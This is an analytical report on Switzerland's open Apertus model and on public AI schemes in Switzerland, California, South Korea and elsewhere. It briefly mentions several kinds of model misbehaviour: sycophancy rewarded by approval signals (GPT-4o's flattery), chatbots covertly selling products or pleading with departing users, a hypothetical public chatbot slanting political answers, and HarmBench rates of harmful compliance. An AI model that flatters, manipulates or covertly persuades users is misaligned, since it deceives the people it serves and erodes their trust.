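Researchers at Switzerland's two federal technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with engineers from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. The centre gave more than 10 million processor-hours on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and related models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The ETH Board, which supervises both universities, and partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom also funded the work.

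Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier, who both advocate public AI, interviewed Schlag for *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). Schlag estimated that about 20 researchers had worked mainly on Apertus for six months and that about 80 other people had helped.

Apertus is publicly funded and fully open, but it is under very little democratic control. Anyone can download the weights, read the training code, rebuild the training data and use the result commercially. The Swiss government appoints the ETH Board and parliament approves its budget, so the scientists answer to politicians only indirectly, as other professors do. Sanders and Schneier report that the team wanted to keep making the decisions about its own project. They point out that citizens usually have more say over a public water or electricity company.

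The team's independence also has an advantage, because a government that could give the scientists orders could decide what Apertus tells people about the government, as China's government does with Chinese chatbots. Apertus is also open, so people who dislike the team's choices can change their own copy, but few voters have the engineers and expensive hardware this requires.

### Choosing and cleaning the text

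Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. In *Apertus*, the project's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text came from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. They trained the larger model on up to 4,096 processors at once.

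A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect the text. The Apertus team also applied newer restrictions retroactively. It checked the January 2025 files of the million English sites and the million sites in other languages that supplied the most text, then removed blocked material dating back to 2013. For example, if a newspaper allowed AI programs in 2019 but blocked them in 2024, the team removed its 2019 articles.

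This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. But the team kept text from sites with no readable file. The method also doesn't protect a novelist whose book someone else has copied onto a site that allows collection.

The protection of personal data was more limited. Software searched for email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers, but it did not look for names, home addresses or medical details. The team also removed the 5% of documents that looked most toxic, but only in nine languages.

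Language models can memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. A model normally learns by predicting every token in a passage. The Apertus team used a method called goldfish loss, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of this training. The method selects them based on the preceding 50 tokens, so it leaves out the same ones each time a passage appears. Because the model isn't trained to predict those tokens in that passage, it is likely to get them wrong when reproducing it.

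To test this, the researchers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training text, some of them 128 times. On average, the models reproduced even the passages repeated 128 times no better than text they had never seen. But they reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages largely intact, including some by Keats and Shakespeare. The web has many slightly different copies of such works, and a changed line break can alter which tokens are skipped in training, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. A modern song lyric that thousands of sites have copied might be memorized in the same way.

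Following the rules also made the model worse at some tasks. When the team tried removing examples with restrictive licences from the data used to train the model to converse, a partly trained version of the smaller model fell from 51% to 25% on a strictly marked knowledge test, although some other scores improved. The team accepted the loss as necessary for responsible development.

### A Swiss charter and a Chinese judge

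The Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 articles on how the model should behave. Article 10 says the model's answers should prevent unhealthy dependence by supporting people's ability to make their own decisions, which many companion apps fail to do. But a good written rule is not enough to ensure that a model follows it, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

To find out whether the charter matched Swiss values, the researchers recruited 163 residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. On average, 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. The least popular article, at 93%, was that the model should educate people without giving advice that requires a professional licence. This is weak evidence of public consent because the sample was small, few people would object to principles such as accuracy and preventing harm, and the survey did not ask people to judge actual answers to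 difficult questions.

To make Apertus follow the charter, the researchers collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects and had several models answer them. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was given the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The researchers then trained Apertus to give answers like the higher-rated ones more often. For about 380,000 less controversial prompts, they rated the answers with a ready-made scoring model based on Meta's Llama.

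A Chinese company's model therefore judged how well Apertus followed a Swiss charter. There is no evidence that this gave Apertus Chinese political views, and the judging model had the charter's full text. The Swiss team's own work is fully open, but Alibaba and Meta do not publish all the data behind their models, so nobody can trace every influence on Apertus to its source.

### How much computing it took

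A standard estimate is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token. For the larger model, that gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The team's more detailed estimate was 6.74 × 10²⁴. The table uses the simpler formula and compares the results with 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model belongs in its most powerful class. The table includes Apertus 1.5, an update for which the team trained both models further.

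| Model | Tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 19 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 71% |

A 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The team plans to train Apertus 2 at a larger scale, which may trigger the stricter duties. Several commercial models have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 14 times the figure for Apertus 1.5.

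The main training run used about 6 million processor-hours, and Schlag estimated that experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million. Sanders and Schneier calculate that this computing would cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour. Their figure excludes salaries, but it is well below the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading commercial system costs.

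### How far behind it is

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models already available to download when it was released. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models whose training data is secret. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
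| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| Writing short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 73.6 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 69.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 56.5 |

The science test offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%, and Apertus did little better. It solved about half as many mathematics problems as Llama. The researchers point out that most of the other models had received extra training in mathematics and programming that Apertus had not yet had.

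The best commercial models were further ahead. Apertus scored about 70% on the general knowledge test, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released a few weeks earlier, scored above 92%, according to Sanders and Schneier. They compare Apertus's scores with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. By that measure, Apertus was almost three years out of date when it was released.

Sanders and Schneier find it somewhat reassuring that, judging from past comparisons, people might still prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time. That may be true of casual conversation, but people also prefer to be told they are right, so their preferences are weak evidence that an answer about medicines or tax is correct.

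Ibrahim (2026) recalls in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that some early users called Apertus "unusable". The team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and sound, can reason before answering and follows instructions better. Ibrahim found that it was closing the gap with its rivals but remained weak on key tasks.

*Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026), by the Swiss web agency Liip, compares two versions of Liip's chatbot, one using Apertus and the other an OpenAI model. The chatbot answers questions about Zurich from the city's official pages. In August, Liip put the same 20 questions to both versions. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 out of 6, up from 4.40 for the original Apertus. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, averaged 5.15. Luna did better on six questions, Apertus 1.5 did better on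 two, and they tied on 12.

The gap was wider in everyday use. Liip's software rated 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers to the public as good, compared with 87% for Luna, a commercial model far from OpenAI's best. When Liip asked who the mayor was, Luna gave the right name and Apertus replied that its documents did not contain it. Differences in the two versions' search software were probably part of the reason. Liip also gave Apertus half as much source text, because each token cost about four times as much as with Luna.

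The gap matters a lot for programming, advanced mathematics and science, and for any question where the user can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It makes little difference to someone who wants a summary of a council meeting or the date of the next paper collection, as long as the search software finds the right page.

Apertus is strong at translation, especially for Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers. The first version translated Romansh better than Llama 3.3 did, and the language's umbrella organisation said in October 2026 that Apertus had improved markedly since, according to Persönlich's *Lia Rumantscha*.

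Apertus is also fairly easy to misuse. On HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the larger original model gave harmful answers 32% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3 and 11% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The team did not train it to resist determined attempts to get around its refusals, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training, and left this protection to whoever runs the service. That is a reasonable choice for a model with modest abilities. If Apertus caught up with frontier models, publishing it in full would be much harder to defend, because nobody could recall the copies.

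### How people reach it, and who relies on it

Most people who want to talk to Apertus have to go through another organisation. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that compares itself to a public library, offers a free chat page. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says people can use the smaller model there without logging in. Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and developers can download it from the website Hugging Face.

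Apertus also powers Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot from Current AI, an international partnership that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* explains that Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage users to stay as long as possible. It shows them how much time and energy they have used, and they can delete all their data with one click. EPFL does not run the service or manage its data.

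These features come from Current AI. Apertus's licence would also allow a company to build a clingy companion on the model, or to instruct it to promote a sponsor's products, as in the experiment with eBook readers. Even Public AI may come under commercial pressure. It relies on grants and donated computing power, some of it from Amazon's cloud business, and Sanders and Schneier report that it will explore advertising and subscriptions to support itself.

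People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to Ibrahim. The number of users could be higher or lower, because one engineer may download a model repeatedly and thousands of people can use a single copy on a server. Its audience is probably tiny compared with ChatGPT's.

A few organisations use Apertus in their work. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it to avoid sending them through a commercial provider, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs it on its own computers to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. EPFL researchers have used it as a basis for medical models. These users want to control their data or know what they are building on, and their tasks do not require the most capable model.

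### Should other countries copy it?

Sanders and Schneier argue that many of AI's harms come from companies' business strategies rather than the technology. Public institutions could train models on properly licensed data, run them on renewable energy and offer them at cost, like a utility. Apertus shows that a small country can do much of this. The team trained it using hydropower and respected websites' opt-outs more carefully than most developers do, and nobody on the team earns more when lonely people use it for longer.

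Switzerland had a head start because it had built Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, before the Apertus team needed it. Singapore's public project, SEA-LION, at first trained its own small models on permissively licensed text. Its recent versions are mostly adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba, which gave better results for the money but left the public agency dependent on companies that do not disclose their training data.

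Joshua Tan, who leads Public AI's service, doubts that most countries have the means or the desire to train a large model. These countries could adapt Apertus instead, and Singapore plans to base a future version of SEA-LION on it. Sharing a model in this way seems a better lesson to draw from Apertus than having every country train its own. But unless other governments shared the cost, Swiss taxpayers would be paying for something that mostly benefits foreigners.

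Sanders and Schneier also see a problem with how Apertus gets its training data. Its developers leave out the work of people who object, but they do not pay the people whose work they use. Commercial developers have started to buy licences for good material, so a public model that relies on text it gets for free could fall further behind.

Apertus is still too weak a competitor to ChatGPT to put much pressure on OpenAI. Few people would switch to a less accurate chatbot because they approve of its charter. Apertus is more useful as insurance, since a canton or newspaper with its own copy can keep working if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws a model.

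### What outsiders can check

The Apertus team publishes its training data and fine-tuning. The NYU Stern center said outsiders would need the same kind of information about ChatGPT to check it for commercial bias.

| What someone might want to know | Apertus | A closed chatbot such as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model trained on a particular website | Search the published lists of blocked sites, or rebuild the data with the team's code | Rely on the company's summary |
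| What kind of answer the training rewarded | Read the training code, the charter and the judge's instructions | Rely on what the company discloses |
| When a fault first appeared | Test saved versions from different stages of training | Impossible without the company's help |
| Whether the model has changed | Keep a copy and compare | Read the release notes and hope they are complete |
| What the service adds, such as hidden instructions or adverts | Ask whoever runs the service | Ask the company |

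If the Apertus team ever added a reward signal like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery, a reader of the published code could find it.

In September 2026 Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant Lumo, agreed to give the Apertus researchers feedback that its users volunteer, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). If the researchers trained the model to earn users' approval, they could repeat OpenAI's mistake even without a profit motive. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* lists tests for bias and toxic language, but none specifically for flattery.

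Full publication can also come late. The team released version 1.5 in July but didn't publish its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), until October, so people used the model for more than two months before they could read the full account of how the team had made it.

Several outside groups have assessed Apertus or its documentation. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability, examined the summary of training data that the AI Act requires. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), it gave the summary 100 for completeness, 70 for correctness and only 48 for the clarity of its general information. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found that the original version's data was thoroughly documented. Heise's *Apertus tested* placed Apertus among the few models whose makers really publish everything, but judged that it could not compete with the leading models. Reviewers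 for a major conference on language technology also accepted the original technical report, published there as *Apertus* (2026).

These checks covered documents and performance. None of them repeated the training, which would cost tens of millions of dollars, or searched all 15 trillion tokens for material that should have been excluded. But a researcher could answer a narrower question, such as whether the filters missed a particular newspaper, for much less money.

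Openness also does not force the team to fix the problems people find. The researchers have voluntarily set up a public page where anyone can report dangerous or faulty answers, but no authority can make them respond. They say they will try to honour requests to delete personal data by updating their filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to download each new version, but they can't make anyone delete the old one.

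## Plans for a public option, and experiments in letting the public set a chatbot's rules

Apertus has too few users to be a serious competitor to OpenAI, but some governments and charities have larger plans. A foundation that France helped to start wants to raise $2.5 billion for public AI. California has a law about a public computing cluster, and South Korea intends to offer every resident a free chatbot from 15 December 2026.

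The idea of a public option is older than AI. In *The Public Option* (2019), the American law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott apply the term to services such as public libraries and state universities.

### How a public model could put pressure on companies

People who dislike the adverts in ChatGPT could move to a public chatbot, provided it was easy to find, nearly as good at the things they use ChatGPT for, and able to import their saved preferences. Quality is a smaller obstacle than it appears from Apertus, because a public service could run somebody else's open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best of these scored three points below the best closed model on a combined index of tests, at 60% of the price. But people leave only over things they notice and dislike. Most participants in the eBook experiment did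 not notice that a chatbot was selling to them, and people tend to enjoy flattery, so an honest public chatbot could lose users to a flattering commercial one.

A regulator could compare companies with the public service. In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer, to be a "yardstick" for private companies' prices. Suppose a companion app's owner claims that a devoted character will inevitably plead with users who say goodbye. If a public companion with similar users pleaded in only 1% of farewells, the regulator would know the claim was false. The public service would not need many users for this comparison, but it would have to publish its figures, and the regulator would need the same figures from the companies. Private utilities complained that public subsidies made the Tennessee comparison unfair, and AI companies would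 probably make the same complaint about comparisons of cost.

Public bodies could refuse a bad contract if they could move their data to an alternative that their staff would accept. California negotiated a 50% discount on Claude for state agencies in June 2026, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The state had no public model of its own, so competition among companies may be enough to lower prices. A public model would help more with terms that every supplier resists, such as a right to inspect how models are trained.

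Researchers could also run experiments on a public model. They might train two copies, reward only one for users' thumbs-up ratings, and measure how much more it flattered people. Such experiments require published training data and code, enough computing power, and a model similar enough to commercial ones for the results to carry over. They don't require the model to have any users, so this is the easiest of these benefits to obtain.

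### Computing power, models and chatbots

Politicians use "public AI" for three different things, and paying for one does not provide the others.

| What the public pays for | Example | Who decides how the chatbot behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | CalCompute, if California builds it | Whoever uses the computers to build or run one |
| A model | Apertus | The Swiss team, and then whoever builds a service on it |
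| A chatbot | South Korea's AI for All | Three groups of private companies, on terms the government sets |

Computing power mainly helps researchers, and it gives ordinary users no alternative to commercial chatbots unless somebody also builds a service. A free chatbot gives users an alternative straight away, but if it runs on a company's closed model, outsiders may learn no more about its training than they know about ChatGPT's.

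### Current AI: $2.5 billion in prospect

Current AI started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). It aimed to raise $2.5 billion within five years. The French government contributed €100 million, and the other backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Salesforce and Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

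By July 2026, commitments to Current AI were still only a little above $400 million. To reach its target on time, it would have to raise nearly $600 million a year from then on. It has also been slow to spend. Its first grants, in June, gave four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon a total of $3.2 million, less than 1% of the money promised. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages. Current AI and an Indian government language unit have also made a pocket device that runs AI offline in 22 Indian languages.

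Ayah Bdeir, its chief executive, told reporters, "Scale is not always the measure." That is a good answer for a language that companies neglect because it has few speakers, but it is less convincing for an organisation that wants to offer the whole world an alternative to commercial AI.

The plan closest to that ambition is Alpha Chat, the experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Ten organisations built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part. EPFL describes it as the first milestone in a 12-month effort to make an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source components.

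Bdeir says the backers expect no return. That removes the usual commercial pressure, but no parliament approves Current AI's budget, and voters cannot remove its leaders. DeepMind is also helping to pay for an alternative to its own products. There is no evidence that it has interfered, though any charity that needs more donations has a reason to keep its donors happy.

### CalCompute: a law without a budget

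In September 2025, California set out plans for CalCompute in the same law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. The law's text, available from Counsel Stack, describes a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", preferably within the University of California, with staff to run it and help people use it. A 14-member consortium would first work out the platform's cost, funding sources and governance, and who could use it.

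A state official would appoint eight of those members from among academics and technical experts, the speaker of the Assembly would appoint three trade unionists, and a Senate committee would appoint three ethicists or advocates for the public. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it, and the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May 2026.

An independent community group that was already working with the state's Government Operations Agency then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's blessing. Elected politicians did not choose its members, who include researchers from seven Californian universities. The consortium plans to finish its report by 1 January 2027, the deadline in the law.

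In November the agency recommended that the state own and operate CalCompute and let independent researchers use it to test advanced models. It suggested funding this with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers. This would protect CalCompute from annual budget cuts, but might not raise much. If verifiers earned $100 million a year, a 10% surcharge would bring in $10 million. California's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year just for their own AI network, according to KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*. They say it would cost a fraction of what commercial services cost. In the same month, the University of California announced another deal to give students ChatGPT.

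California also has a smaller public network, CENIC AIR, already in operation. It links 1,044 graphics processors at more than 20 campuses, according to SDSC (2026), the San Diego supercomputer centre that helps run it. If those processors were as fast as the Swiss ones and could work as a single machine, they would need about eight months to repeat the main training run for Apertus. Because they are scattered across the state, they are better suited to running models and to many small research projects, which may be enough for a campus that wants to stop renting a chatbot.

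### South Korea: a free chatbot from private companies

South Korea's AI for All is the most ambitious of these plans. It would give all 51 million residents free chatbots without usage limits, and agents that help them deal with public services. The programme is due to launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026) and run through 2030 (Stan, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, 2026).

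The science ministry chose three groups of companies from six applicants, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. The ministry is supplying 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors this year and has promised to help with running costs later, according to Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*.

People will be able to reach the services by messaging app, text or phone call. Kakao is putting its version inside KakaoTalk, whose 49 million users will not need to install anything, according to 박 (2026), in *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*. This gives it a far better chance of wide use than Apertus. It still has to compete with ChatGPT, which nearly 23 million Koreans used in February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *South Korea Promises Free Homegrown AI Chatbot This Year* (2026).

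The bidding terms show that the government also wants to build up Korea's AI industry. At least half the models in each service must be Korean and independently trained, and at least 30% of use must go to Korean models from other companies. President Lee Jae Myung wants the country to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China.

So public money pays for access, while private companies build the models and run the services. Those companies still have shareholders, and a free chatbot is a good way to find customers for paid products. How far AI for All removes the commercial pressures found in ChatGPT will depend on its contracts, including whether they allow adverts and what they let the companies do with people's conversations.

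### What a free public chatbot would cost

The Korean plan provides figures for a rough estimate. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026), one B200 produces about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs a model with 70 billion parameters. Each user asks four questions a day, each answer has 500 tokens, and demand at the busiest time is six times the average. With 256 processors, a service could then handle:

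256 × 10,000 × 86,400 seconds ÷ 6 ÷ (4 × 500) ≈ 18.4 million daily users

At the commercial rates that Sanders and Schneier used for Apertus, $6 to $10 an hour per processor, 256 processors would cost $13 million to $22 million a year, or about a dollar per user.

That is too low for a service people would choose over ChatGPT. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and better models are often larger. The table keeps the 18.4 million daily users but changes the assumptions about reasoning length and model size.

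| Tokens per answer, including reasoning | Size of model | Processors | Yearly cost of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 billion parameters | 256 | $13–22 million |
| 5,000 | 70 billion parameters | 2,560 | $135–224 million |
| 5,000 | 500 billion parameters | About 18,300 | $1.0–1.6 billion |

The last row is calculated as if processors slow down in proportion to model size, which is pessimistic because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. By the same arithmetic, South Korea's 512 processors could serve 37 million people a day under the first set of assumptions but only 3.7 million under the second. The companies must also invest, so the service will have more capacity than that.

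The middle row seems the most reasonable starting point. Its $180 million for processors, plus an assumed $100 million for staff, web search, safety work and user support, comes to $280 million a year, or about $15 per daily user. Public bodies already pay similar amounts. California State University paid OpenAI $17 million for ChatGPT, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*. The contract lasted about 18 months and the university has 460,000 students, so it cost roughly $25 per student per year, and many of them will not have used it daily.

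Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at 5 to 10 times a year. At either rate, processors soon become a minor expense for a service that keeps the same quality. But users compare a chatbot with the best one available, and staying near the best is getting more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI.

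The next table applies Epoch's 13-fold fall to the processors and keeps the other $100 million constant. The second row's training figure is the upper end of Sanders and Schneier's estimate for Apertus. The third row adds a tenth of Anthropic's computing bill, which is a guess at what a serious public competitor would need.

| Plan | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a model of constant quality | $280 million | $114 million | $101 million |
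| Also train a model on the scale of Apertus each year | $380 million | $214 million | $201 million |
| Run the service and spend a tenth as much as Anthropic on computing | $4.3 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion |

If costs fell only fivefold a year, the first plan's cost would still fall to $136 million in the second year. The last figure is unlikely to come true because Anthropic's spending cannot grow fourfold for long, but even the first-year figure is close to what the BBC collects from its licence fee. The United States government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants in the 12 years to 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), which is as much as Anthropic now spends on computing in about six months.

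A medium-sized country can therefore afford a good free chatbot, but probably only the richest governments, or a large group of governments, could afford a public frontier model. To keep up, the cheaper chatbot would have to switch regularly to new open-weight models, but the companies that make those models could stop publishing them.

### Letting the public write the rules

Public ownership does not guarantee that the public has a say in what a chatbot does. Some of the best-known attempts to give people a say came from private companies.

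In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. The sample was broadly representative by age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote for or against short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis groups people who vote alike and scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. This favours statements that do well in every group and prevents a majority from simply outvoting a minority. If there are two groups, one three times the size of the other, a statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A statement with 70% support in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although it has less support overall (70% of participants, compared with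 77.5%).

The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, then rewrote the most widely supported ones as instructions for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on impartial information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution by having a model judge which of two answers followed a principle better.

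According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers tested. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

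The experiment showed that a thousand people could write usable rules without making a model worse. But choosing rules by agreement leaves out most of the hard questions. Participants disagreed, for example, over whether a chatbot should put the common good before individual liberty, so the constitution included neither position. Anthropic also kept control throughout. It helped choose the participants, remove statements and word the rules, and it did not have to use the result in its products. It later added a principle on disability to Claude's constitution because of the experiment, but its own staff led the writing of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

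In its collective alignment work, reported in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. Judging actual replies is harder than endorsing a principle such as fairness. OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's own rules, and looked for disagreements between the model's rankings and the participants'. Participants mostly agreed with the existing rules. Where they did not, OpenAI's staff decided which suggestions to adopt, postpone or refuse.

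| Exercise | What the public did | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed rules and voted on them | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI |
| Survey on the Apertus charter, 2025 | Agreed or disagreed with 11 rules the researchers had written | The Apertus team |

The Swiss AI Initiative, the public institution in this table, sought the least input from the public. According to Sanders and Schneier, it has said it intends to set up a democratic process with wider participation to refine the charter. It could also bind itself in a way the companies did not, for example by promising to adopt any rule backed by two-thirds of a representative panel, or to explain within 90 days why it rejected a rule, as American aviation officials must do when they reject crash investigators' recommendations.

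Such a panel's power should have limits, since a majority might want a chatbot to insult a minority or reveal private facts. A court or an independent board could strike out rules like that. But if a company or a minister can strike out any rule, the panel is only advisory.

### Propaganda and the record of public broadcasters

The most serious objection to a public chatbot is that a government could use it for propaganda, as China's government uses private ones. Democratic governments have dealt with the same danger in public broadcasting for a century, with mixed results.

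In its 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that about 60% of British people trusted BBC News, making it one of the country's most trusted news sources. A royal charter protects the BBC's editorial independence, although ministers influence the appointment of its chair and set the licence fee. In *Auntie Knows Best?* (2013), Stuart Soroka and colleagues compared six countries and found that viewers of public news generally knew more about current affairs than similar viewers of commercial news. The benefit varied between countries, depending partly on how well the law protected the broadcaster's independence and how much of its money was public.

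Public broadcasters show how vulnerable publicly run institutions can be to political pressure. International election observers concluded in 2020 that Poland's broadcaster, TVP, had served as a campaign tool for the sitting president. After the opposition won the next parliamentary election, its culture minister dismissed TVP's managers within a week of taking office. In 2023 South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol approved the dismissal of the head of the public broadcaster KBS, who had taken office under the previous government. The US Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from political pressure, but in July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved.

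A public broadcaster can therefore be both independent and trusted, but laws that protect it may not survive a government determined to control it. A chatbot would also be easier to abuse, because it talks to each person alone. Rivals and journalists can complain about slanted evening news because everyone sees the same broadcast, but they might not notice if a chatbot gave a slightly kinder account of the government only to people who seemed undecided.

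Openness would protect a chatbot better than it would a television station. If the operator published the model and every standing instruction, newspapers could ask their own copy thousands of political questions and compare its answers with the official service's. Having several operators, as South Korea will, would also help. But all three Korean groups depend on the same ministry for processors and money, so they may be reluctant to offend it.

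### Waste, lagging quality and private suppliers

Governments have a poor record with large computer projects, and people may ignore a public chatbot. If a service costing $280 million a year attracted one million daily users instead of 18 million, it would spend far more per user, although it would also need fewer processors. The falling cost of AI is a reason to start small and rent computing power. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and cheaper ways to do the same work could appear before a government had finished paying for it.

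A chatbot four months behind the best would be good enough for many everyday tasks. But a lawyer or programmer would probably keep paying for a commercial model, so public competition would put little pressure on companies at the top of the market.

Dependence on private suppliers is harder to avoid. The Swiss and Korean projects both use Nvidia's processors, and Amazon's cloud business helps run the free Apertus service. The American government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June and could restrict chip sales as well. A public body that rents its processors could lose its service overnight, even if it keeps its own copy of the model. South Korea has some bargaining power, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI processors need.

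### A public chatbot would still need a regulator

A public option could make regulation easier. Its engineers would know from experience how training goes wrong, and its published figures would help regulators check companies' excuses. But it would not directly protect people who stay with private services. A 13-year-old who wants a romantic companion is unlikely to go to a government chatbot instead, and a public model would not give anyone the right to inspect a private company's training.

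A public chatbot could also cause many of the same harms, including flattering users if its managers sought their approval to justify its budget. In South Korea, people may discuss their debts or health with a service that also helps them apply for benefits. A mistake could cost them money, and a leak could expose a lot of their personal information.

South Korea has an AI safety institute and a law, in full force since January 2026, that imposes duties on risky uses of AI in ten fields, including public services. But according to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026), the country still has to build the capacity to evaluate how AI systems affect hiring, credit and public services. The science ministry leads enforcement of the law, but it also runs AI for All and promotes the industry, so it would have to investigate its own project.

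Britain dealt with a similar conflict at the BBC, whose own governing body used to judge most complaints about it. In 2017 the government made Ofcom the BBC's regulator. South Korea could likewise put AI for All under a body outside the science ministry. The country's privacy commission already has power over how the services handle people's conversations, and in 2025 it got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in South Korea. But the commission has no general power over what a chatbot tells people.
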